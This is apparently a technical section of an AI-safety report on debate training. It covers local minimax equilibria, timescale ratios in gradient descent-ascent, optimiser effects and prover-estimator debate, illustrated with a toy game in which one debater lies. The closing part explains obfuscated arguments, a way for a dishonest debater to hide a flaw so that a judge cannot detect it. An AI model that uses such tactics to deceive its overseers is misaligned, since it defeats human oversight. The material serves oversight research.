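
A large network might be able to behave like a random mixture of smaller ones. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) start by observing that a payoff can be an irregular function of a network's weights and still be a simple function of the behaviour those weights produce. If Alice follows one policy half of the time and another policy the rest of the time, her chance of winning is the average of the two policies' chances. A large enough network can mix policies this way by taking a random number as input and acting as one sub-network when the number is low and as another when it is high.

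From this they derive a minimax theorem for neural networks, but the guarantee is weak. Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, a pair of networks with p parameters each can come within ε of an equilibrium against opponents with only about ε√p parameters. For ε = 0.1 and p = one trillion, those opponents have roughly a hundred thousand parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out large move-order effects between debaters of equal size, and it covers much simpler networks than language models.

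Their experiment was more encouraging. They trained two small networks by gradient descent-ascent on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides an army among several battlefields, here three. Any fixed division is easy to beat. As training went on, the networks learned to vary their divisions, and an opponent who best-responded to them gained less and less. In this game at least, a single pair of networks came close to a policy that is safe to commit to first. However, Blotto has far fewer possible behaviours than debate in natural language.

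Forgetting can also make the order matter again. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She gets a proper shot only if the two choices match. If she always goes left, the goalkeeper learns to dive left, and if she randomises each choice separately, the choices often clash. Under their scoring, she can guarantee only 0 if her policy is fixed first, but gets 1 if the goalkeeper's is. Using one coin toss for both choices would remove the difference, but she would have to remember the result.

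Debaters don't usually have this problem, because they can reread the transcript. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) restates the standard result that, for players who forget nothing, randomising at each decision is equivalent to randomising over whole plans. Cross-examination is an exception by design. The earlier copy of a debater doesn't know what the original has since said, so a dishonest debater who improvises is in the same position as the shooter.

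Protocol designers can avoid the question by ensuring that an honest debater loses nothing by committing to a policy first. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires an honest policy, fixed in advance, that wins with high probability against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. The prover-estimator theorem of 2026 guarantees only that for every Alice there is a Bob who can hold her in check. It may be a different Bob for each Alice, so it matters that Bob adapts second.

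### Does ordinary training have a leader?

Researchers disagree about whether commitment order is the right way to think about training. Jin and colleagues argue that most adversarial problems in machine learning have a built-in order. In adversarial training, for example, a developer picks an image classifier and an attacker then looks for distortions that fool it, so the classifier leads. Gidel and colleagues accept this example but doubt that it generalises. When two networks learn at similar speeds, neither can find a best response in the few steps before the other moves again. Gidel and colleagues argue that such training should be expected to converge, if it does, to a point that is stable for both players.

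Both arguments seem right. Jin and colleagues describe the problem a developer wants to solve, while Gidel and colleagues describe what the usual training procedure does. The same mismatch occurs in debate. Once a company deploys Alice, her weights stay fixed while critics, users and later models can look for her weaknesses, so the developer wants an Alice who does well as the leader. Gradient descent-ascent with equal learning rates makes neither debater the leader. Because it moves by small steps, it could at most find a local version of a Stackelberg equilibrium, which Jin and colleagues call a local minimax point.

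## What is a local minimax point?

A local minimax point is a pair of policies where neither debater can gain by slightly changing their own policy, given that Bob can respond to Alice's change with a small change of his own. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, except that the policies are compared only with nearby ones.

A gradient gives no information about distant weights, so even training a single network finds at best a local minimum, a point that nothing nearby improves on. The definition of a local minimum is agreed for one player, and the global minimum always satisfies it. For two players, researchers first had to decide how to define a local minimax point, and the leader's best commitment is not always one.

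### Why not a local Nash equilibrium?

The obvious candidate applies the Nash inequalities to nearby policies only. A pair (x*, y*) is a local Nash equilibrium if there is some distance δ > 0 such that

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

for every x within δ of x* and every y within δ of y*. If f is smooth and neither player is at the edge of the allowed range, both slopes must be zero there. In addition, f must not curve downwards as Alice's weights vary or upwards as Bob's do.

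Jin and colleagues object that such points may not exist even in very simple games. The sine game has none, because Alice can gain by leaving a peak of the wave, Bob can gain by leaving a trough, and either can gain by moving from any other point. Jin and colleagues also object that the definition gives the same answer whichever player moves first.

Their example of the difference is the payoff f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², which we can read as a miniature of the debate with two lies. At x = 0 Alice is honest. As x rises above zero she leans towards lie 1, and as it falls below zero she leans towards lie 2. Bob at y = 0 favours neither refutation, a positive y prepares him for lie 1, and a negative y prepares him for lie 2. The payoff is measured from what Bob gets when Alice is honest and he favours neither. The term −x² means that lying pays against an unprepared Bob, 5xy means that the right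 preparation helps him and the wrong one hurts him, and −y² is the cost of specialising. (This reading makes sense only for small x and y, since a win rate can't leave the range from 0 to 1.)

Bob can't gain by moving away from the origin, because when Alice is honest, f = −y² and any specialising lowers his score. But Alice can gain, because when Bob plays y = 0, f = −x² and either lie improves her score. So the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. The game has no others, since the origin is the only point where both slopes are zero.

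But Alice's gain depends on Bob not responding. When she moves to x = 0.1, f falls to −0.01. If Bob then moves to y = 0.25, f rises to 0.0525, and she would have done better to stay honest.

### Letting the follower adjust

The definition that Jin and colleagues propose gives Bob this chance to adjust. A pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a distance δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to zero as δ does, such that for every δ up to δ₀

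f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y*,

for every x within δ of x* and every y within δ of y*. The left-hand inequality means that Bob can't gain by a small change. The right-hand one means that if Alice moves by up to δ, Bob has some reply within h(δ) that leaves her no better off than before.

The function h sets how far Bob may move for a given move by Alice. The limit can be a hundred times the size of her move or a hundredth of it, but it must shrink to zero as her move does. If h is zero, Bob can't move and the definition becomes that of a local Nash equilibrium, so every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point.

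In the miniature debate, suppose that Alice has moved to x = 0.1. The best Bob can do depends on how far he may move:

| Bob may move by | Highest f he can reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0100 |
| 0.01 | −0.0051 |
| 0.02 | −0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.25 | 0.0525 |

Lying no longer gives an advantage once Bob can move by about 0.021, roughly a fifth of the distance Alice moved. The same proportion holds for every size of move, so h(δ) = δ is more than enough and the origin is a local minimax point.

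The sine game has local minimax points too. At any peak of the wave, Bob can cancel a move by Alice with an equal and opposite move, which keeps f at 1.

*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022) offers a useful way to think about the definition. Alice prepares for the worst policy Bob could have within a small range around his current one, while Bob only has to respond to Alice's actual policy. Her policy must be locally best against that worst case, however narrow the range becomes. The paper also proves that a point that qualifies under one standard measure of distance between weights qualifies under the others. This is convenient for neural networks, where there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sets of weights.

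### Curvature after the follower adjusts

We can't check the definition directly for every small move, but we can usually use second derivatives to determine whether a point satisfies it. Let A be the curvature of f in Alice's weights (∇²ₓₓf), B its curvature in Bob's (∇²ᵧᵧf), and C the interaction (∇²ₓᵧf), which measures how Alice's slope changes when Bob's weights do. These are numbers if Alice and Bob have one weight each, and matrices if they have many. A matrix of second derivatives is called a Hessian.

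Start from a point where both slopes are zero, and let Alice move by u and Bob by v. With one weight each, f changes by approximately

½Au² + Cuv + ½Bv².

If B is negative, Bob's payoff is a small dome and his best reply is v = −(C/B)u. Substituting that reply leaves

½(A − C²/B)u².

Alice can't gain by a small move if the expression in brackets is positive. For many weights, the conditions are that B is negative definite, meaning that f curves downwards in every direction of Bob's weights, and that

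A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ

is positive definite, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction of Alice's. This matrix is the Schur complement, and here it is Alice's curvature after Bob has adjusted. A point with zero slopes that meets both conditions is a strict local minimax point. If B is negative definite but the Schur complement is flat in some direction, the point may or may not qualify, and second derivatives can't tell.

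Because B is negative, −C²/B is at least zero, so Bob's adjustment can never make deviating more attractive to Alice. A strong enough interaction can therefore deter Alice from a deviation that would benefit her if Bob did not adjust.

In the example, A = −2, B = −2 and C = 5. Alice's own curvature has the wrong sign, but after Bob's adjustment it is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5. We can confirm this by computing Bob's best reply outright. His slope, 5x − 2y, is zero at y = 5x/2, and putting this into the payoff gives

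−x² + 25x²/2 − 25x²/4 = 21x²/4,

which is lowest at x = 0. It is half of 10.5 times x², as the general formula predicts. Since the payoff is exactly quadratic, the conclusion holds for moves of any size, and the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the whole game when Alice leads.

If Bob leads and Alice follows, the origin fails the test. The follower must be unable to gain from a small change while the leader stays fixed, but Alice can gain because her own curvature is −2. The order also changes the payoff. If both weights have to stay between −1 and 1, Alice stays honest when she leads, and f is 0. When Bob leads, the best he can do is y = 0, Alice goes all the way to one of the lies, and f is −1. The classification of quadratic games by Zhang and colleagues implies that, without those limits, no Stackelberg equilibrium exists with Bob as leader, since Alice could lower f without bound.

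Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff independently derived the same conditions in 2019, starting from the follower's reply. If B is invertible, Bob's zero-slope condition defines a reply r(x) for every x near x*. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a point where both slopes are zero, B is negative definite, and f(x, r(x)) curves upwards in x. That curvature is the Schur complement, so in a zero-sum game a differential Stackelberg equilibrium is the same thing as a strict local minimax point. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, add that in almost all smooth zero-sum games, in a precise mathematical sense, every local Stackelberg equilibrium is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

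### Flat directions and distant replies

A debate between neural networks may well not be a typical smooth game. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output unchanged, so f is exactly flat along that direction and B can't be negative definite. This kind of flatness is harmless because such a change in Bob makes no difference to Alice, whatever she does. We can therefore leave that direction out of the test.

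The flatness that comes from honesty is more troubling. If Alice never lies, Bob's reward doesn't depend on how well he would refute a lie. If we remove the penalty for specialising from the miniature debate and simplify the interaction, the payoff becomes −x² + xy. The origin is still a local minimax point, because a Bob who can move by ε can keep f at or above ε|x| − x², which is nonnegative when |x| ≤ ε. But it isn't a strict one, since B = 0. When Alice is honest, Bob can drift away from y = 0 without losing reward, and then one of the lies benefits Alice. Irving and colleagues similarly warned that honest debaters could forget how to expose lies. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent never converges to the origin of this game, whatever the learning rates.

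*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition, prompted by another awkward case, the payoff −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶, which equals −(x − y³)². Bob's best reply is the cube root of x, which brings f back to zero, so the origin is a local minimax point. But when Alice moves by 0.001, Bob has to move by 0.1, a hundred times as far, and when she moves by a millionth, he has to move ten thousand times as far. The definition of a calm local minimax point rules this out by requiring h(δ) to be at most some fixed multiple of δ. Every strict point is calm, because Bob's best reply there is roughly proportional to Alice's move. Calmness seems a reasonable requirement for debate, since Bob is a poor safeguard if the ratio of his move to Alice's grows without limit as her moves get smaller.

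Even a refined definition doesn't account for replies that are far away. Jin and colleagues give the example payoff 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. For each x, Bob has two good replies, one near y = π and one near y = −π. Alice's best commitment is x = 0, where both replies give him 1. If she moves to x = −0.1, the reply near π gives him only 0.94, but the one near −π gives him 1.06, so she should stay at x = 0.

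A local test can't detect this. At (0, π) it allows Bob only small adjustments, and against those Alice gains by lowering x. Her slope there isn't even zero. If she keeps lowering x while Bob stays close to π, they end up at about (−1, 2.94), on the edge of the allowed range. That pair passes even the local Nash test, with f at 0.39, so Alice seems to have improved a great deal. But Bob's other reply, at about −3.34, would give him 1.65, which leaves Alice much worse off against his best reply than she was at x = 0. The two refutations in the debate with two lies could be far apart in the same way, and Alice would then look safe only because nobody had tried Bob's other refutation.

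Some games have no local minimax point at all. With f = y² − 2xy and both weights between −1 and 1, Bob always does best at one end of his range. If he is at y = 1, Alice gains by raising x, but once she reaches x = 1, he gains by moving away from y = 1. Similarly, if he is at y = −1, Alice gains by lowering x until she reaches x = −1, where he gains by moving away. Alice's best commitment is again x = 0, but only because Bob could respond to a change in x by jumping from one end of his range to the other.

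Jin and colleagues prove that the leader's best commitment passes the local test if, for every fixed Alice, f curves strictly downwards around each of Bob's local maxima and all of those maxima are equally good. In debate, this would mean whenever small changes can't improve Bob, he is already the best possible critic of that Alice. Researchers have established properties like this for some simpler problems in machine learning, but there is little reason to expect them of a language model learning to find flaws in arguments, because a critic can easily get stuck on one kind of objection.

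### What counts as a small change to a debater?

The definition is in terms of changes in weights, and Jin and colleagues had image generators and classifiers in mind. In a language model, a small change in weights slightly shifts the probability of each possible next word. Bob therefore makes some of his existing arguments a little more often and others a little less, rather than learning a new one. This happens in every debate at once, because he uses the same weights in all of them.

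Suppose Bob refutes a certain lie in 2% of the debates where it comes up, and a small change multiplies the odds by 1.1. He now refutes it in about 2.2% of them, and a large enough batch of debates would show the improvement. If he started at one in a billion, the same change would take him to 1.1 in a billion, an improvement too small to detect in any realistic training run. Strictly speaking, the refutation is within reach in both cases, because the mathematics uses exact slopes and curvatures, but in practice it is within reach only in the first.

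Bob's weights stay the same when he responds to what Alice says in a debate, so his response does not count as a change in this sense. The function h limits only how far his whole policy can shift after Alice's shifts. If Bob already knows both refutations, his policy may not need to shift, and then honesty can be a local Nash equilibrium.

Replacing Bob with a different model, or training him for weeks against a frozen Alice, is not a small change either, since the small steps of a long training run can add up. At a local minimax point, there is no guarantee about where such a change would take him. Kenton and colleagues' comparison of each Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob is close to a local test, though it tries only the directions that training happened to take. Continuing to train Bob against a frozen Alice, as Buhl and colleagues propose, searches further and could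 find distant replies that a local test misses.

The definition also assumes that after Alice moves, Bob can adjust while she stays put. When one model plays both parts, as in the mathematics debates, neither player can stay put while the other moves, so the local minimax test doesn't strictly apply.

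## How does training one player faster change where gradient training ends up?

If Bob learns fast enough, Alice takes the role of the leader, and gradient training can stop circling and settle. Apart from degenerate cases, it can then settle only at local minimax points with Alice leading. But it isn't guaranteed to settle, and how fast Bob must learn depends on curvatures that nobody can realistically measure in a language model.

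### How honesty could undo itself

Irving and colleagues feared a cycle that would start when Bob is good at refuting lies. Lying loses, so training makes Alice honest. Bob then has no lies to refute, and he loses the skill as his weights change for other reasons. Eventually Alice happens to try a lie and wins with it. Training reinforces the lie, and Bob has to learn the refutation again.

How far the lie spreads depends on how quickly Bob relearns. In the miniature debate from the previous section, the payoff is f = −x² + 5xy − y². As before, positive weights stand for lie 1 and Bob's preparation for it, and negative weights for lie 2. If Alice has drifted to x = 0.1 while Bob is at y = 0, her slope is −2x + 5y, so she gains by leaning further into the lie as long as y is below 0.4x. Bob's slope is 5x − 2y, so he gains by preparing for lie 1. If both have a learning rate of 0.01, he needs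 nine steps to remove her gain from further lying. If his is 0.04 and hers stays at 0.01, he needs three.

At equal speeds, the worse problem is that Alice doesn't stop when she gets back to honesty. By then, Bob has reached about y = 0.1 and is specialised against lie 1. That makes lie 2 attractive, so she keeps going until she is about as far into lie 2 as she ever was into lie 1. Bob then switches to preparing against lie 2, and she turns back. A full cycle takes about 137 steps, and Alice is exactly honest twice in each one.

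Over a lap, f averages zero, the same as its value at the honest equilibrium, so average rewards wouldn't reveal the cycle. Playing debaters from different stages of training against each other, as Kenton and colleagues did, is more likely to reveal it.

### The same game at two speeds

Let Alice's learning rate be η and Bob's τη, where τ is the timescale ratio:

x ← x − η ∇ₓf(x, y)

y ← y + τη ∇ᵧf(x, y)

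When the steps are small, the weights closely follow the solution of

dx/dt = 2x − 5y

dy/dt = τ(5x − 2y),

where one unit of t corresponds to 1/η steps. The coefficients form a matrix called the Jacobian, with rows (2, −5) and (5τ, −2τ). Its trace is 2 − 2τ and its determinant is −4τ + 25τ = 21τ. With one weight per player, the origin is stable if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is always positive here, so the origin is stable exactly when τ is above 1.

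The eigenvalues of the matrix describe the motion in more detail. They are

1 − τ ± √((1 − τ)² − 21τ).

The real part gives the rate at which the distance from the origin grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.

| τ | Eigenvalues | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 ± 3.20i | Each lap is 2.7 times as wide as the last |
| 1 | ±4.58i | Every lap is the same |
| 4 | −3 ± 8.66i | Each lap is about a ninth as wide as the last |

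At τ = 4, Alice still overshoots honesty on her way back from lie 1, but only to x = −0.034, compared with −0.109 at equal speeds. When τ exceeds about 23, both eigenvalues are real and the circling stops.

At τ = 1 the origin is a centre, so the idealised path goes round it forever at the same distance. Real training takes finite steps, and each one lands slightly outside the curve. With η = 0.01, the loops double in size about every 660 steps. Even with a good ratio, training fails if the steps are too large. At τ = 4, Alice's learning rate has to stay below about 0.071, according to a formula from Fiez and Ratliff.

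The threshold of 1 comes from the two players' own curvatures. With A for Alice's curvature and B for Bob's, as in the previous section, the trace is τB − A. At a strict local minimax point the determinant is always positive and B is negative, so if A is negative too, the point is stable when

τ > A/B.

Here both curvatures are −2. Bob has to train faster if lying is more tempting against an opponent who doesn't react, or if his own payoff is flatter. If his penalty for specialising were only 0.1y² instead of y², τ would have to exceed 10. As that penalty approaches zero, the threshold goes to infinity, which is why no ratio makes training converge in the game −x² + xy. If A is positive, lying has no benefit even before Bob reacts. The point is then a strict local Nash equilibrium, which is stable at every ratio with any number of weights.

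Now suppose only the learning rates change, so that Alice learns much faster than Bob. Both weights must stay between −1 and 1. Alice goes all the way to one lie and stays there while Bob slowly learns to refute it. When he has moved 0.4 towards the right refutation, she switches to the other lie, and he has to start again. She is almost never honest, and f averages about −0.95, close to the −1 that Bob gets if he has to commit first.

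### What the theorems guarantee

Jin and colleagues studied what happens as τ goes to infinity. They call a point stable if every eigenvalue of its Jacobian has a negative real part, so that small-step training started close enough returns to it. For any twice-differentiable f, their theorem has two parts:

- Every strict local minimax point is stable once τ is large enough.
- Any point that is still stable at arbitrarily large τ is either a strict local minimax point or a point with zero slopes where Bob's Hessian is degenerate, meaning that his curvature is zero in some direction.

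Intuitively, a very fast Bob can move a long way while Alice barely moves, so he reaches his best nearby reply to each small change she makes, as the definition of a local minimax point assumes.

No single ratio τ works for every game. Jin and colleagues show that for any fixed τ, some game has a strict local minimax point that is unstable, and some game has a stable point that is not a strict local optimum no matter which player leads. The first result is easy to see from the formula A/B, because one can always choose a game in which Bob's payoff is flatter.

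Fiez and Ratliff proved a version for finite ratios. It covers points where both slopes are zero and where neither Bob's Hessian nor the Schur complement (Alice's curvature after Bob has adjusted) is singular. Such a point is a strict local minimax point if and only if there is a finite τ* such that the point is stable for every τ > τ*. They also proved that if a resting point is stable at equal speeds but is not a strict local minimax point, it is unstable for every τ above some finite τ₀.

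They present this as closing the gap between equal speeds and an infinite ratio, but the limits that Jin and colleagues use already imply that each strict local minimax point has a finite threshold. The more useful addition is a way to calculate that threshold, τ*. It is the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the curvatures at the point, or zero if there is none. The number of rows in that matrix is the product of the two players' numbers of weights, so two debaters with a billion weights each would need 10¹⁸ rows. The developer would also have to know the equilibrium already to build the matrix.

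Fiez and Ratliff simulated these effects in small games. In one, with two weights per player, the threshold is exactly 2. Training circled the equilibrium at τ = 2 and converged to it at 2.5, 3, 5 and 10. In another game, training at τ = 0.75 settled at a point that was not an equilibrium of either kind, while at τ = 5 and τ = 12 it converged to a nearby Nash equilibrium instead.

A third game had several equilibria, and the speed ratio determined which one training reached. From the same starting point, equal speeds led to a distant local Nash equilibrium, while ratios above 1 led to a much closer local Stackelberg equilibrium. This matters for debate because a payoff may have both honest and dishonest local minimax points. If Bob trains fast, all of these points are stable, and the theorems give no reason to expect training to reach an honest one.

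All of these guarantees are local. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that the region from which training converges could be arbitrarily small, and that their theorem doesn't rule out cycles farther away. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructs a game with one weight per player and a single equilibrium. If either player stood still, the other would reach its best reply by following the slope. Training at equal speeds converges from starting points near the equilibrium, but circles forever from some that are farther away. Mourrat notes that modified versions of the training do converge under the same conditions if the two speeds are far enough apart.

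### Why Alice doesn't have to look ahead

In a zero-sum game, Alice can become a leader without reasoning about how Bob will respond, provided that Bob has already found his best response. Her update uses only her current gradient, with Bob's weights held fixed.

Let φ(x) = maxᵧ f(x, y) be Alice's loss once Bob has responded as well as he can, and let r(x) be that response. If r changes smoothly, the chain rule gives

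dφ/dx = ∇ₓf(x, r(x)) + ∇ᵧf(x, r(x)) · r′(x).

The last term, the look-ahead term, accounts for how Bob's response will shift when Alice moves. It is zero at Bob's best response because his own slope, ∇ᵧf, is zero there. Danskin's theorem extends this result to responses that don't change smoothly or that lie at the edge of Bob's range, as long as the best response is unique.

In the miniature debate, Bob's best response to x = 0.1 is y = 0.25. Alice's ordinary slope there is −0.2 + 1.25 = 1.05, which equals the slope of φ(x) = 21x²/4, so she moves back towards honesty at the right rate. When Bob was still at y = 0, her slope was −0.2, so she moved further into the lie. Making Bob faster keeps him closer to his best response, which keeps Alice's slope closer to the slope of φ.

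The argument needs more care when Bob has several equally good responses. In the game 0.2xy − cos y from the previous section, Bob has two best responses to Alice's best commitment. Alice's slope there is about 0.63 against one and −0.63 against the other, so following either slope alone would move her away from that commitment.

Jin and colleagues deal with this by assuming that before each of Alice's steps, Bob finds a reply within ε of the best one anywhere, not just nearby. Alice then takes an ordinary gradient step, again without a look-ahead term. They prove that a step chosen at random from a run of T steps will on average be close to a stationary point of φ. The error is the sum of a term that falls as 1/√T and a term proportional to ε. A developer would find it hard to check that Bob's replies met the assumption.

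When the game isn't zero-sum, the look-ahead term can change where training ends up. Suppose the developer dislikes specialised critiques and penalises Bob by an extra 9y², without giving that amount to Alice. Bob now maximises −x² + 5xy − 10y², so his best response is only y = x/4, while Alice still minimises the original f. Her ordinary slope is −2x + 5x/4 = −0.75x, so gradient descent moves her towards lying. But if we put Bob's response into f, her loss is 0.1875x², so lying makes her worse off. Adding the missing look-ahead term, 1.125x, would correct her slope to 0.375x.

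The origin is unstable however fast Bob learns, because the Jacobian's determinant, −15τ, is always negative. To fix this, Alice would need the look-ahead term itself, and calculating it means solving a system of equations involving Bob's Hessian at every step, which Fiez and Ratliff consider too inefficient for practical use. The problem doesn't arise in the mathematics debates, because the two rewards always add up to one, but a length penalty that applied only to Bob would bring it back.

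### What happened with image generators

Researchers were training one player faster before most of this theory existed. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator corresponds roughly to Alice and the discriminator to Bob. According to Fiez and Ratliff, Heusel and colleagues showed in 2017 that giving the two networks different learning rates improved the images on several datasets. The accompanying convergence argument applied only if training started near an equilibrium that was already stable, so it couldn't be used to determine which equilibria a difference in speed would stabilise.

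Fiez and Ratliff tested the ratio more systematically. They kept the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001, set the discriminator's to one, two, four or eight times that, and repeated each run three times. They scored the images by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. After 300,000 updates, with the weight-averaging setting that worked best on CIFAR-10, the mean scores were:

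| τ | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.40 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.72 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.45 | 5.21 |

Most of the improvement came from doubling the discriminator's learning rate, and raising the ratio between the players' rates from four to eight made the scores worse. This is what we would expect if some separation helps but too much slows convergence. However, only the discriminator's learning rate varied, so 0.0001 may have been too low for it regardless of the ratio. The runs also used an adaptive optimiser and an objective that wasn't zero-sum, neither of which the theorem strictly covers.

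Training the discriminator faster doesn't always make the equilibrium stable. In a much simpler GAN with one weight per network, the payoff behaves like xy near the equilibrium and has no curvature for either player. The eigenvalues are then purely imaginary at every ratio τ, so a faster discriminator only makes training circle the equilibrium more quickly. Penalizing large discriminator weights adds curvature and makes the equilibrium stable at every ratio. With a weak penalty, training converged faster at τ = 8 than at τ = 16, even though it still circled a little at τ = 8.

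The miniature debate has a similar optimum. If Alice's learning rate is fixed, small-step training converges fastest at a ratio τ of about 23. Above that, the rate of her progress falls toward 10.5, the curvature of φ. In practice, Bob's learning rate is also limited because large steps make training unstable. Once he reaches that limit, τ can rise further only if Alice's learning rate is lowered. At τ = 100, her learning rate would be a hundredth of his.

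### How large must the ratio be, and what does noise cost?

Around 2020, theorists began to analyse two-timescale training as approximate gradient descent on φ, with Bob's fast updates keeping Alice's slope roughly correct. Lin, Jin and Jordan did this for problems where Bob's payoff is concave, so that he faces a single dome. Later work allowed a less regular payoff under a condition called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz, or PŁ, inequality:

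½‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − f(x, y)).

The bracket on the right is the gap between Bob's score and his best possible score. The inequality means that his slope is steep whenever this gap is large, so he never gets stuck at a lower score. The difficulty of the problem depends on the condition number κ = ℓ/μ, where ℓ limits how quickly the slopes can change. In the miniature debate ℓ = 5 and μ = 2, so κ = 2.5.

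Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proved that a guarantee for all such games requires τ to be of order κ². For smaller fixed values of τ, Ha constructs games in which Alice has two weights, Bob has five, and training never approaches the solution, even though φ is a simple bowl and both players use exact slopes. Earlier work shows that τ of order κ is enough when Bob's payoff is a dome and training starts near an equilibrium.

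These are worst cases, and a particular game may need much less. If Bob's penalty for specialising were only 0.1y² in the miniature debate, κ would be 25 and κ² 625, while the actual threshold would be 10. But a developer who doesn't know the curvatures can't tell which figure is closer to what the debaters need.

Noise makes training much more expensive. Debate training estimates slopes from a limited number of verdicts, so each update contains random error. If σ² is the variance of that error and ε is the slope of φ that we are willing to accept, the number of steps grows in proportion to

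κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴,

leaving out factors that don't depend on κ, ε or σ. Doubling κ multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 16, and so does halving ε. Ha proves that no fixed ratio with a constant or decreasing learning rate can improve on this in general.

Raising τ beyond order κ² doesn't help with noise either. A random error in Bob's weights pushes Alice off course before he can correct it, and she recovers slowly because she moves slowly. In Ha's example, her recovery takes about τ/κ² times as long as the original push. A variant called Smoothed-AGDA, which pulls Alice's weights towards a slowly moving average of their past values, lowers the powers of κ in the two terms from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2.

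These rates are for the average slope over a whole run, and the final weights could be worse than the average. Fiez and Ratliff's theorem covers the final weights, and they extend it to noisy slopes if the learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule, but it applies only near an equilibrium.

The PŁ condition is also doubtful for debate. A Bob who almost never produces a refutation may be far from his best score but have a gradient near zero, and a higher learning rate doesn't help if the training batch contains no example of the refutation. Training Bob faster therefore helps more when a skill has started to fade than when he has lost it completely.

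### Adaptive optimisers can change the ratio

Developers usually train large models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam instead of plain gradient steps. Adam averages recent gradients (momentum) and divides each step by their typical size. Both features affect the results above.

Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, found that momentum has the opposite effect in games from the one it has in ordinary minimisation. Near an equilibrium, if plain training at equal speeds has an eigenvalue λ, their approximation to Adam has one proportional to

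λ − cλ²,

where c is positive and grows with the step size and with (1 + β)/(1 − β), and β is the amount of momentum. For the payoff xy, λ = ±i, so λ² = −1 and the real part becomes +c. Adam therefore moves away from the equilibrium whatever its settings. With a common choice of β = 0.9, the factor (1 + β)/(1 − β) is 19, compared with 1 when there is no momentum. More generally, less momentum let training converge over a wider range of step sizes in games where rotation dominates. Their analysis assumes exact gradients, but their experiments with GANs, which used noisy ones, fitted its predictions.

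Adam's division by gradient size can also cancel the timescale ratio. With plain gradient steps, multiplying Bob's gradient by four has the same effect as multiplying his learning rate by four. With Adam, the divisor also grows about fourfold, so his steps stay almost the same size. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system in which Adam did not preserve the different learning speeds that the researchers had set through the size of each component's updates.

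Setting separate learning rates avoids that cancellation, but the ratio between the players' step sizes can still drift if each player's steps depend on its own past gradients. *Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training with standard adaptive step sizes can fail to converge unless the initial ratio is chosen carefully, and it proposes an algorithm that controls the ratio explicitly. In debate, if Bob has met no lies for a while, his recent gradients may be small, so an adaptive optimiser could give him unusually large steps when a lie reappears. That might help him relearn the refutation quickly, but it would also amplify the noise in his updates while Alice is honest.

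## Why does prover-estimator debate need a prover that leads and an estimator that follows?

Prover-estimator debate needs Alice, the prover, to lead because its proof constructs a winning Bob, the estimator, from her policy, which must be fixed first. An honest Alice doesn't need Bob's policy to be fixed first, since a single honest policy does well against every Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol for arguments that both debaters know are flawed even though neither can find the flaw. They recommend giving Bob more training updates than Alice so that he can act as the follower. But their proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, so training may never find him.

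### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob won by pointing to a false count at every step. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by giving what they called an obfuscated argument, which has an error somewhere but is too large to search.

Their simplest example uses factoring. Let x be the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters know from a quick test that x isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She takes the numbers up to the square root of x, where the smaller factor must lie, splits them into two ranges, and says that neither contains a factor. One of these statements is false. If Bob could reliably tell which, he could keep choosing the right half, and after about a thousand choices he would have factored x. If he has to guess, he will almost certainly end up in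 a range with no factor in it, and the judge will find that Alice's last statement is true.

Bob can still insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases the judge sees that every step that gets checked is right, and the debaters disagree only about whether a hidden flaw is likely. Barnes and Christiano found no way to tell the two cases apart except by checking a large share of the steps.

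They don't think factoring itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in a proof that x is composite. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports their answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, a dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

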